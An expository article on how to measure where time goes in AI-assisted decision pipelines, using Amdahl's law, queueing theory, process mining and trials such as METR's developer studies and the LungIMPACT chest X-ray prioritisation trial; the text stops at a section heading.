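# Measuring where time goes in AI-assisted decisions: medicine, finance and defense

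## What a decision pipeline is and how its speed is stated

A decision pipeline is the sequence of stages from the event that calls for a decision to the action that follows from it. In a hospital, the pipeline may run from a scan to a treatment; at an insurer, from a claim to a payment; and in a military headquarters, from a report of a target to a strike. Organisations in these fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the stages, and they often state the benefit as speed, such as an answer in minutes instead of days or a process that runs ten times faster. A reader can interpret such a figure only by knowing which stages it covers, when the clock started and stopped, and what the figure is being compared with. Most of the vocabulary for describing pipeline speed comes from operations management, the study of how work moves through factories and offices, and from computer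 engineering, where arguments over speed claims go back to the 1960s.

### One loan, from application to payout

An invented case introduces the terms. At nine on a Monday morning, the owner of a bakery applies to a bank for a loan to buy an oven. A clerk looks through the papers, finds that a tax return is missing and emails the baker, who sends it on Wednesday morning. An analyst then spends five hours working out whether the bakery can afford the repayments. The analysis goes to a loan officer, who gets to it on Thursday, checks it and recommends the loan. A credit manager, who has the authority to commit the bank's money, signs on Friday morning. The bank sends out its payments in a single run at one o'clock that afternoon, and the baker has the money 100 hours after applying.

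| Stage | File arrives | File leaves | Turnaround time | Working time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Mon 9:00 | Wed 9:00 | 48 h | 1 h | 47 h |
| Analysis | Wed 9:00 | Wed 14:00 | 5 h | 5 h | 0 h |
| Human review | Wed 14:00 | Thu 14:00 | 24 h | 1 h | 23 h |
| Approval | Thu 14:00 | Fri 10:00 | 20 h | 0.5 h | 19.5 h |
| Action | Fri 10:00 | Fri 13:00 | 3 h | 0.5 h | 2.5 h |
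| Whole pipeline | Mon 9:00 | Fri 13:00 | 100 h | 8 h | 92 h |

This bank uses no AI, so the loan officer reviews a colleague's work. When an AI system does the analysis, human review is the stage at which a person checks, changes or approves its output. The process without the AI tool is the baseline, and every speedup is relative to some baseline, even if a report doesn't state it.

Other writers divide the sequence differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Polites (2006), in *From Real-Time BI to the Real-Time Enterprise*, discussed a model popular among business-software practitioners, which divides the delay after an event into data latency, analysis latency and decision latency. Polites objected that the model leaves out the time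 an organisation needs to implement its decision. That time matters to the baker, who cannot buy an oven until the approved money arrives.

End-to-end time is the clock time from the first event of the pipeline to the final action, which is 100 hours for the baker's loan. It consists of working time, when a person or machine is acting on the case, and waiting time, when the case sits untouched, either between stages or within one. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) measures efficiency as the ratio of working time to total time, which is 8% for this loan. It also sorts waits by cause, and several of those causes apply here. The loan officer is busy with other files, the credit manager has gone home for the night, and the payment waits for its batch.

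Turnaround time is the clock time from when a case arrives at a stage to when it leaves, including waiting. In the example, human review has a turnaround time of 24 hours, although the officer needs only one hour. In practice, people use the term for whichever part of the process they measure. *Mapping Turnaround Times (TAT) to a Generic Timeline*, a systematic review of the medical literature, found 19 different definitions in laboratories and 11 in radiology. The most common radiology definition ran from the completed X-ray to the available report. Others began with the doctor's request or ended with the completed X-ray.

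Throughput is the number of cases that a pipeline completes per unit of time. Suppose the bank's analysts can finish six loan files a day and the loan officer has time to review four. The bank then completes at most four loans a day, and review is the bottleneck, the stage whose capacity limits the throughput of the whole pipeline. Throughput alone does not show how long a case takes. Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a semiconductor factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress on average, so a wafer spends an average of 45 days in the factory.

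Some stages run in parallel. On Monday the clerk also orders a report from a credit registry, which arrives that afternoon. Getting it instantly would not bring the payout forward, because the file would still lack the tax return. The critical path is the chain of dependent stages that determines the end-to-end time, so only shortening that chain reduces that time. Doing so may take more work. *Prescriptive Process Monitoring for Cost-Aware Cycle Time Reduction* (2021) describes a lender whose customers respond faster to phone calls than to emails, though calls take more staff effort. A fifteen-minute call on Monday might have saved the baker a day, but a call helps little when a case is slow because the employee handling it is busy.

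Finally, suppose the baker has had an account at the bank for years, and the bank's computers score every business customer each night. On Wednesday the analyst would only have to look up the score. Precomputed work like this, done before the clock starts and reused when the decision is due, can cut a stage from five hours to seconds. A fair comparison has to account for this work somewhere.

### Amdahl's law

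If the bank buys a tool that does the analysis ten times faster, the baker's gain can be worked out with reasoning that goes back to a 1967 conference paper by Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* defended the single fast processor against designs with many processors side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for data-management housekeeping. This work appeared to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors could not speed it up. Amdahl estimated that even if engineers halved the housekeeping, it would still limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential rate.

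The paper contains no formula. Later writers condensed the argument into one, which now carries Amdahl's name:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the baseline's total time that goes to the improved stage, s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole pipeline becomes. The formula follows from setting the original total to 1. The unchanged stages still take 1 − p, the improved stage now takes p / s, and S is the old total divided by the new one. The new total can't be shorter than the time the unchanged stages take, however fast the improved stage becomes.

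The baker's loan takes 100 hours, 5 of them for the analysis, so p is 0.05. If the analysis becomes ten times faster, s is 10 and the stage shrinks from 5 hours to half an hour. The whole process then takes 95.5 hours, which makes it 100 / 95.5, or 1.047, times faster. An analysis that took no time would raise this only to 1.053. Halving the 48 hours spent gathering the papers would make the whole process 1.32 times faster without any AI.

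Speeding up a stage helps more when that stage takes a larger share of the total time, but the limit on the overall gain can still be lower than one might expect. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical chip-design project in which engineers spend a fifth of the time generating the design. A tool that does this twenty times faster speeds up the whole project 1.235 times, and an infinitely fast one would speed it up 1.25 times.

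The overall speedup depends on which hours are used to calculate p. Analysis takes 5% of the baker's 100 clock hours, but 5 of the 8 hours that bank staff spend working on the file. Measured in working time, the tenfold faster tool cuts 8 hours to 3.5 and makes the bank's work 2.3 times faster. Both results are correct, but the bank's finance director may care more about the 2.3 and the baker about the 1.047. A press release that gives the larger number without saying that it measures working time could lead the baker to expect the money too soon.

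Even the 4.5-hour saving is a best case, since the formula assumes that everything outside the improved stage takes the same time as before. Suppose the loan officer has no free hour before 13:00 on Thursday. The file now leaves analysis at 9:30 on Wednesday instead of 14:00, but it waits 27.5 hours instead of 23, and the money still arrives at 13:00 on Friday. Wang makes the same point about chip design, where a faster tool may save no elapsed time if its output was already available before a mandatory review.

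Review can also grow, because someone has to check what the machine produced. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) notes that an assisted task takes at least as long as a person spends specifying it, waiting for the draft and checking it, however good the model is. The paper applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI models on professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. If the expert reviews every draft, the work gets at most 3.7 times faster, even if the draft is instant. OpenAI had announced that the models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, counting only the models' time.

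A reasonable reply to Amdahl is that people rarely keep the problem fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of human effort in AI-assisted work, treats human judgement as the part that no number of AI agents can speed up, but offers Gustafson's law of 1988 as a counterpoint. Under that law, extra capacity lets people take on more problems in the same time. A bank whose analysis takes half an hour might assess small loans that it used to turn away unread. This would increase the bank's throughput, but the baker's case would still take nearly 100 hours.

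### Time, output and staff

Suppose the maker of the analysis tool advertises it as "90% faster", with "ten times the output" and "a hundredth of the staff". The first phrase refers to time per case, the second to throughput and the third to labour, although they sound like increasingly strong versions of one claim.

"90% faster" describes time per case, but it can mean two things. A 5-hour analysis would take 30 minutes if the phrase means 90% less time, or about 2 hours 38 minutes if it means 90% more speed, which is 1.9 times as fast. Dean Tullsen, in lecture slides on computer architecture, calls "60% speedup" correct for 1.6 times as fast, but notes that people often misinterpret it. In an exercise in Walla Walla University's *Computer Abstractions and Technology*, one system finishes in 10 seconds and another in 15. The faster system is 1.5 times as fast and takes 33% less time, while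 the slower one takes 50% more. It is safest to give both times in hours or minutes and let the reader calculate the ratio.

"Ten times the output" is a claim about throughput. A bank can reach it by hiring ten times as many analysts, even if each still needs five hours per file. Lecturers at the University of Washington illustrate the difference between throughput and response time with two aircraft on the route from Washington to Paris. Concorde made the trip in 3 hours and the Boeing 747 in 6.5, but the 747 carried 470 passengers to Concorde's 132, so it delivered about 60% more passenger-miles per hour. Which aircraft performed better depends on whether one is a passenger or an airline. Some changes raise throughput but worsen response time. The Walla Walla slides give pipelining as an example, a processor design that works on several instructions at once.

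A pipeline's speed also depends on what is counted as output. If the analysts go from six files a day to sixty while the loan officer still reviews four, the bank produces ten times as many analyses but pays out the same number of loans. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) describe this as a bottleneck that moves from generation to verification, and they show that under some loads waiting can grow even as the average task gets faster. Consistent with this, research reported by MIT Sloan concluded that the effect of AI tools on productivity depends more on whether they ease downstream constraints than on whether they automate one stage.

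"A hundredth of the staff" is a claim about labour, the hours people work for a given output. Software that took the same five hours over the baker's accounts, with nobody watching, would remove all of the analyst's labour without shortening the baker's wait. The claim is also incomplete unless it specifies which steps it covers. A bank that replaces a hundred analysts with one, at the same output, has cut the labour of analysis to a hundredth. But each loan still needs the clerk, the officer, the manager and the payments staff, so the labour per loan falls only from 8 hours to about 3, a little over a third.

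The three quantities move together in one special case, where a person handles one file at a time from start to finish with no waiting. If that person's time per file halves, output doubles and labour per file halves. Most organisations do not work this way, so a figure for one quantity cannot substitute for another.

### How a true figure can mislead

A speed figure can be accurate for its stage and still leave a false impression of the whole. Computer scientists have known the problem for decades. Bailey (2009), in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, lists tricks that include presenting the speed of a program's inner core as the speed of the entire application, and comparing a new system with old code on an obsolete machine. Most of the scientists whom Bailey asked considered elapsed wall-clock time the most reliable measure. For a decision pipeline, these are the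 main ways in which a true figure can mislead:

- The clock starts late, for example on Wednesday morning when the file is complete, and 48 of the baker's 100 hours drop out of the count.
- The clock stops early, for example at the loan officer's recommendation, 23 hours before the baker has any money.
- The figure covers easy cases only, such as salaried customers with complete papers, and a self-employed baker with a missing tax return has no reason to expect the same.
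- The baseline is weak, because the bank compares the tool with its slowest branch, or with a paper process that it gave up years ago.
- Some people go uncounted, such as a clerk who types the accounts into the system beforehand or an officer who corrects its mistakes afterwards.
- Quality falls, as in Lijo's example of two analysts with the same AI draft, one of whom takes 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures while the other finishes in six and sends them on.

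## How to find out which stage takes the time

Using Amdahl's formula requires knowing what share of the total time each stage takes, and few organisations have those figures to hand. The bakery loan had a complete timetable because the case was invented. A real bank would have to observe its staff or work out the hours from timestamps that its computers already store. Every method misses some part of the pipeline, so two careful studies of the same process can produce different shares.

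### Watching people work

In a time-and-motion study, an observer follows a worker and notes when each activity starts and ends. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 20 emergency physicians at a busy urban hospital. The researchers drew up a list of tasks, with rules for telling them apart, and trained one observer to use it. The observer shadowed each physician for one shift and pressed a button on a tablet whenever the task changed, and an application recorded the time to the second. Physicians spent a median of 34.1% of the shift at the computer and 26.9% with patients.

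The tablet could record only one task at a time. When a physician typed while talking on the phone, the observer judged which task had more of the physician's attention and switched buttons when that changed. For privacy, the observer stayed outside patients' rooms and counted all the time inside as patient care. Physicians also finish their notes after the shift, so Henreid and colleagues added computer logs for up to 48 hours afterwards and found a median of 1.3 more hours at the computer.

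Direct observation is expensive, and people may work differently when someone is watching. A more basic problem for measuring a decision pipeline is that the observer follows a physician, not a patient. While the physician treats one person, nobody records how long another person's test results sit unread. To measure that wait, a person or a system has to follow the case.

### Timestamps and process mining

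Software for handling loans or claims usually stores a row for every step, with the case number, the activity, the person and the time. Process mining reconstructs the course of each case from these rows. The method of Lashkevich and colleagues first identifies which earlier step each step had to wait for, which the order of the rows alone does not show. If the tax return arrives before the credit report in some cases and after it in others, the two steps probably run in parallel, with neither depending on the other. A step's waiting time is the time between the end of the step it depended on and its own start.

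The method next assigns each stretch of waiting to one of five causes, which it checks in this order:

- batching, when a case is ready but has to wait for others that staff will process together with it;
- contention, when the person is busy with cases that arrived earlier;
- prioritisation, when the person has taken a later case first;
- unavailability, for instance at night;
- extraneous factors, which cover whatever is left, such as a customer who has not replied.

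Each minute is assigned one cause, so the parts add up to the whole wait. The breakdown also shows what a faster tool could change. If the loan officer gets through files more quickly, files spend less time waiting behind other files, but they still wait overnight while the office is closed.

Lashkevich and colleagues assume that each person works on one case at a time, and warn that the method does not suit logs with a lot of multitasking. The method also requires a start time for each step. Many systems record only when someone finished, so a loan officer who opened a file at nine, went to a meeting and saved the file at noon may seem to have worked on it for three hours. Anything before the first row of the log is missing, including the evenings the baker spent filling in the application.

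### Health-record logs and idle time

Hospitals have much more detailed logs. Certified electronic health-record systems have to keep an audit log of who viewed, edited or printed any part of a patient's record, and researchers use these logs to estimate how long clinicians work. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 studies that did so. Analysts sort one user's actions by time, assign each action to an activity such as writing notes, and add up the intervals between actions. Long intervals are hard to interpret. If a doctor opens a test result and the next click comes three minutes later, the doctor may have been reading, talking to the patient or getting coffee.

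Most analysts use a cut-off to decide which gaps between clicks count as work. Suppose a doctor clicks at 0, 4, 14, 104 and 107 seconds. If only gaps shorter than 5 seconds count, the total is 7 seconds of work. A 45-second cut-off gives 17 seconds, and a 5-minute cut-off gives 107, about 15 times the first total.

This range is realistic. Epic, a large vendor of health-record systems, uses 5 seconds, while researchers who process the logs themselves have used values from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. Only 34 of the 58 studies that reported active time explained how they defined it, and only eight of all 102 studies reported checking a measure against another source. Logs are more reliable for fixed events than for durations. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, the audit log contained the physician's log-in for all 101 visits, while human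 observers noted it at 76.

The cut-off matters especially when the tool being studied writes text. A doctor who used to type a note now reads a draft, and short cut-offs tend to drop silent reading, so logged time may fall more than actual working time. Evaluators have not agreed on how to correct for this. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, published in July 2026, uses Epic's 5-second rule. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, from the same month, counts time in the text editor only up to the last keystroke, which leaves out a final read-through.

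### Tracing a request through software

When every stage is a computer program, engineers can follow a case directly, using distributed tracing. The first program to receive a request gives it an identification number. Each later program passes the number on and records when its own part started and ended. Engineers then collect the records with the same number into a timeline of the request across many machines.

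Suppose a bank's website takes 140 milliseconds to quote an interest rate. Two programs start together. One scores the applicant's credit report in 100 milliseconds, and the other adds up past account transactions in 60. A third program uses both results to calculate the rate, which takes another 40. Critical-path analysis works backwards from the end of this timeline. The rate calculation started when the credit score arrived, so the critical path consists of the scoring and the calculation. The account program finished 40 milliseconds before the calculation started, so making it faster would not shorten the total time.

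Speeding up a step on the critical path can change the path. Halving the scoring time to 50 milliseconds saves only 40 milliseconds, because the calculation then waits for the account program. Causal profiling, which Charlie Curtsinger and Emery Berger introduced in 2015, estimates such effects before anyone writes the faster code. It works within a program whose parts run in parallel. To imitate a scoring step that is 50 milliseconds faster, the profiler leaves scoring unchanged and pauses the other parts for a total of 50 milliseconds while scoring runs. With these pauses, the request in the example takes 150 milliseconds. Subtracting the 50 milliseconds of pauses gives 100 milliseconds, the time the request would take if scoring were actually that much faster.

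Tracing covers only programs that engineers have instrumented, and it normally ends when the answer appears on a screen, when human review may just be starting. Causal profiling requires pausing everything except the stage being studied. A bank can't pause its loan officers to find out how much a faster analysis would help, so it needs a model or a trial for the human stages.

### How AI agents spend their time

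AI agents are a useful test of these methods because they log nearly everything they do. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. According to *SPORK* (2026), the model reasons, calls a tool such as a web search, waits for the result and then continues. The total time therefore consists of inference (running the model to produce its output), tool calls and anything else included in the measurement.

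*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of everyday use, with about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A session can contain many requests, with gaps between them. *AgentCgroup* (2026) includes the time it takes to start the agent and its isolated working environment, and *JS²* (2026) compares web searches with short coding problems.

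| Source | What the clock covers | Model inference | Tool calls | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One request to a coding agent | 41% | 60% | |
| Zhu and colleagues | A whole session | 3% | 5% | 92% gaps before the user's next message |
| *AgentCgroup* | A task, including start-up | 40–45% | 13–24% | 31–48% start-up |
| *SPORK* | Database and web-research tasks | | 16–37% | |
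| *JS²* | Web searches and short coding problems | 60–99.9% | | |

Tool time depends partly on the task. Running a few lines of test code takes almost no time, whereas a web page may load slowly and building a large program can take minutes. In the developers' logs, the 4% of tool calls that took over a minute accounted for 85% of the tool time. Inference time also varies. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, found that model calls take longer in the later steps of a task, when the prompts have grown.

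Even within the same logs, the estimated gain from a faster model depends on where the clock starts and stops. By Amdahl's formula, a model that answered instantly would make the average coding request about 1.7 times faster, but the average session only 1.03 times faster. Zhu and colleagues label the gaps in a session "human thinking", although some developers left sessions open for days. Capping each gap at an hour reduces the human share of session time from 92.3% to 64.3%, and an instant model would then make the average session 1.17 times faster.

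A machine category can also include human time. For example, one of the "tools" in these logs is a function that asks the user a question. For Codex, 18.6% of the time between a tool call and its result fell outside the tool's own running time, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of the longest delays occurred because developers were slow to approve a command.

Inference time includes waiting in a queue, because many users share the same servers. According to *JS²*, generating text causes most of the inference delay when few requests arrive at once, and queueing becomes the main cause as the number rises.

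### Why waiting grows with load

Little's law gives the average time at a stage without timestamps, as long as the backlog stays roughly the same size. With a few assumptions, it also shows how waiting depends on how busy the stage is.

Take one loan officer who reviews files in order of arrival. Files come in at random moments, at an average rate of λ per hour, and each takes s hours on average. The review times vary in such a way that the time already spent on a file is no guide to how much longer it will take. The load, ρ = λs, is the fraction of time the officer is busy. A new file finds L files ahead of it on average, each of which still needs s hours, and then takes s hours itself. Its average total time T is therefore Ls + s. By Little's law L equals λT, and substituting this gives:

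T = s / (1 − ρ)

If a review takes an hour on average, the results are as follows.

| Load | Average wait | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 h | 2 h |
| 80% | 4 h | 5 h |
| 95% | 19 h | 20 h |

Near full load, slightly faster work can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose an AI tool cuts the average review from 60 minutes to 54. For an officer at 95% load, the load drops to 85.5%, and the average file leaves after 6.2 hours instead of 20. In an office at 50% load, the same tool would reduce the average total time from 2 hours to about 1 hour 38 minutes.

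If an analyst working at 50% load handles each file before the busy officer, a file spends about 1 hour with the analyst and 20 with the officer. Even an instant analysis would save only that 1 hour, because the same number of files would still reach the officer each day. Cutting six minutes from each of the officer's reviews would save nearly 14 hours per file. If the faster analysis led the bank to accept 4% more applications, the officer's load would rise to 98.8%, and a file's average time with the officer would rise from 20 hours to 83.

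Real offices differ from this model. If files arrived exactly on the hour and every review took exactly 55 minutes, nobody would wait. Colleagues who share a queue can also take on each other's work at busy times. An office can take urgent cases first, as hospitals do with some brain scans, which shortens the wait for those cases and lengthens it for the others. But when arrivals or working times vary, waiting rises steeply as a stage nears its capacity. An evaluator who records only the minutes of work saved, and not the load, can't tell whether the customer gained six minutes or most of two working days.

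### Attributing a change to the tool

Once the bank knows its stage times, it can introduce the tool and measure again. The simplest design compares the months before with the months after, but the difference will also include the effects of anything else that changed, such as the season, the staff or the interest rate. A bank that buys the tool after a terrible quarter will probably see some recovery even if the tool is useless, because a more ordinary quarter usually follows a terrible one. A branch without the tool can serve as a comparison, but only if stage times at both branches would otherwise have changed in the same way.

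Randomising by case removes most of these problems. A computer decides by chance which files the officer reviews with AI, so the two groups are alike on average and are handled in the same weeks. However, they also wait in the same queue. Suppose the officer at 95% load uses the six-minute improvement on half of the files, chosen at random. The average wait falls from 19 hours to about 9 for both groups. Comparing the groups shows the six-minute difference in review time but not the ten-hour drop in the average wait, because both groups benefit from it.

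Randomising by day captures the tool's effect on the whole queue, because the officer uses it for every file on an AI day. Some of the benefit still carries over to days without AI, since a backlog cleared on Tuesday shortens the waits on Wednesday. Staff who know the schedule may also save awkward files for an AI day. Randomising by week reduces the carryover, but a 20-week trial has only 20 units to compare, and one unusual week can distort the result.

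A stepped-wedge trial suits an organisation that plans to give everyone the tool eventually. All branches start without it, and every two months a branch chosen by lot switches over, until all have it. Analysts use the branches that have not yet switched to track the general trend in loans. Because the months with AI fall later on average than the months without it, they have to separate the tool's effect from that trend, and a wrong assumption about the trend biases the estimate. Staff experience with the tool complicates the estimate further, since staff at the first branch may have used it for half a year when the last branch begins.

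### Felt and measured time in software development

Asking users how much time they save costs far less than running any of these trials. METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, tested how reliable the answers are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was randomised by case. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools, and they recorded how long they worked on the task, including any changes after a colleague's review.

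The developers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The measured times were also the developers' own reports, so the trial does not show that people can't report time. Logging time only requires remembering how long a task took, but estimating the effect of AI also requires guessing how long the same task would have taken without it, because nobody did the same task both ways. The researchers could also check the logs against screen recordings. They labelled 143 hours of video by activity, to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

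The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by people who knew large, demanding projects very well. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues thought better tools could reverse the result, and that even the tools of the time might plausibly speed up work on smaller or unfamiliar projects.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable because of which developers and tasks entered the trial, and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did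 take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Randomization could balance only the tasks that developers submitted, so the trial lost many of the cases in which AI would have helped most.

Task times had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and found it difficult to say how long either task had taken. METR has suggested assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout the study. That would ease the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the comparison would have less statistical power.

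Methods that avoid a trial require an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated staff members' working time with AI from their transcripts, by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. It also had to estimate the time without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that used estimates of this kind to study work on OpenAI's Codex software, treats the resulting time savings as an upper bound, because without AI engineers would have built less, or something else.

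Surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) reported in May that workers' median estimate was that they had become three times as fast, but they estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they remembered the earlier gap between how long work felt and how long it took. The section on clinical notes describes tests for the same problem that compare clinicians' impressions with their computer logs.

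### From writing code to releasing software

Even a correctly measured gain applies only to the stage where it was measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, to find out how much such gains carry through to later stages. The study counted output at successive stages: lines of code, saved sets of changes called commits, larger changes proposed for colleagues to review, and published releases that others can install.

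They compared developers' activity before and after adopting an AI tool against a control group. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without their knowing. They also checked whether people adopt tools when they are about to be busy. After developers took up GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, their commits jumped but soon fell back. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%, compared with 109% for AI agents that work alongside the developer.

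For all generations of tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, the estimated output after adoption shrinks from stage to stage:

| Weekly output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes proposed for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Part of the drop at the first stage may occur because agents tend to write more lines of code for the same function. That would not explain why commits rise by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this difference to human work in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for this work, so code accumulates while waiting for it. However, the bottleneck may be moving. Agents that work on their own raised commits by only 34% but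 proposed changes by 72%, which suggests that they help directly at the later stage as well as supplying it with more code.

The figure for releases is the least certain in the table. The analysis had to leave out most developers in the sample because they had published no releases before they adopted the tools. The effect also varied by product, from a 29% rise among adopters of Claude Code to almost none among adopters of Codex. Outside GitHub, the researchers found more new apps in several large marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. All of these figures measure throughput, so they don't show whether any particular feature reaches its users sooner.

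## Chest X-rays: faster reports, no faster cancer diagnosis

Hospital records, unlike counts of software releases, contain dates for each patient, so researchers can check whether speeding up one stage led to an earlier outcome. LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial in England, checked this for AI that sorts chest X-rays.

### The pathway and the trial

A family doctor who suspects a lung problem requests a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the image at a hospital, and the patient usually goes home. The image joins a queue, called a worklist, until a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reads it and writes a report. If the report suggests cancer, the patient needs a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail, then a specialist appointment, tests to confirm the diagnosis and finally treatment. Under national guidance, hospitals should perform the CT within 72 hours of a suspicious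 X-ray, preferably on the same day. In April 2025 the median wait was two days for the X-ray report and 15 days for a chest CT.

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by getting suspicious X-rays read sooner. Their trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 in five NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The software, Qure.ai's qXR, looks for 29 kinds of abnormality and marks them on the image.

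The software analysed every X-ray in the trial. On days when prioritisation was on, it also sent an alert to the worklist when an X-ray looked abnormal, so that staff could read that image first. On days when prioritisation was off, the software sent no alert, but the reader still saw its marks when reporting the X-ray. The trial therefore compared two ways of using the same AI, and it can't show what would happen in a hospital without AI.

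The researchers randomised weekdays at each site. They did not require anyone to read a flagged X-ray immediately, and staff in both arms could review an image on the spot if local procedure allowed it. According to the trial's ISRCTN registration, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the gain was expected to come from patients on "on" days, who might wait in the department while staff checked the result and have a CT that same day if possible.

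### Results at each stage

The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, of whom 558 had lung cancer. Doctors diagnosed 269 of these cancers after X-rays taken on "on" days and 289 after those taken on "off" days. All times below are measured from when the radiographer took the X-ray.

| Time from X-ray to | "Off" days, median | "On" days, median | Ratio, on/off (95% confidence interval) |
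|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 h | 34.1 h | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| CT, when the report was coded for one | 7 days | 6 days | 1.02 (0.81–1.28) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
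| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

The ratios compare geometric means, a type of average that gives less weight to a few very long waits. A ratio of 0.98 means the typical time was 2% shorter with prioritisation. Only the time to the report was clearly shorter, and cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly.

The same-day CT scans that were supposed to produce the gain were rare. Staff performed 88 CTs on the day of the X-ray with prioritisation and 84 without it. Within the 72-hour limit, they performed 241 with prioritisation and 236 without it.

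About 3.4% of patients had a CT within 14 days when prioritisation was on, compared with 3.0% when it was off, which hints at an effect. Comparing median times among only the scans done within 14 days can't reveal such a change, because a scan that moved from day 20 to day 10 would be a new addition to that group. But this count was not one of the trial's planned outcomes, so it is weak evidence, and time to diagnosis did not fall noticeably.

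Even the 13 hours saved on the report may be partly an artefact of randomising by day. The median report time was 47 hours, so many X-rays from an "off" Tuesday were still unread on Wednesday. If Wednesday was an "on" day, its flagged X-rays could be read before them. Prioritisation would then delay the "off" reports as well as speed up the "on" ones, and the difference between the arms would overstate the time saved.

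### Thirteen hours in 46 days

Taken at face value, 13 hours is 27% of the median report time but only 1.2% of 46 days. By Amdahl's formula, if reporting takes 47 hours of a 46-day pathway, even an instant report would speed up the pathway by a factor of only 1.04.

This also limits what the trial could detect. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly a week in either direction. If every patient with cancer had received the diagnosis exactly 13 hours sooner, the ratio would have been about 0.99, which the trial could not have distinguished from no change. The same applies to the CT scans within 14 days, where the interval includes a gain of about 17 hours. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten days, and the result does count against the original hope that faster reports would lead to much faster care.

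Amdahl's formula gives only a rough guide here, because the median report time covers tens of thousands of patients, nearly all without cancer, while the median time to diagnosis covers only those with it. Even for the same patients, the medians of the stages may not add up to the median total. Suppose three people wait 1, 2 and 9 days for a report, and then 9, 2 and 1 days for everything else. The median is 2 days for each part, but the totals are 10, 4 and 10 days, with a median of 10. Averages do add up, and here they are 4 days for each part and 8 days in total.

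In the table, the median time to CT is longer than the median time to diagnosis, although the CT normally comes first. More than 13,000 patients had a CT at some point, many of them much later and for reasons unrelated to the X-ray, such as an emergency department visit. Woznitza and colleagues therefore added the two narrower CT measures.

Of the 558 patients with cancer, 450 had X-rays that both the AI and the human reader had judged abnormal, and their times show more clearly where the delay occurred. Their median time was 8 days to CT and 38 days to diagnosis, so most of the delay probably came after the CT. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, gave a similar explanation in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Woznitza's examples included telling the patient, booking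 the CT and finding a clinic appointment.

### When the AI and the reader disagreed

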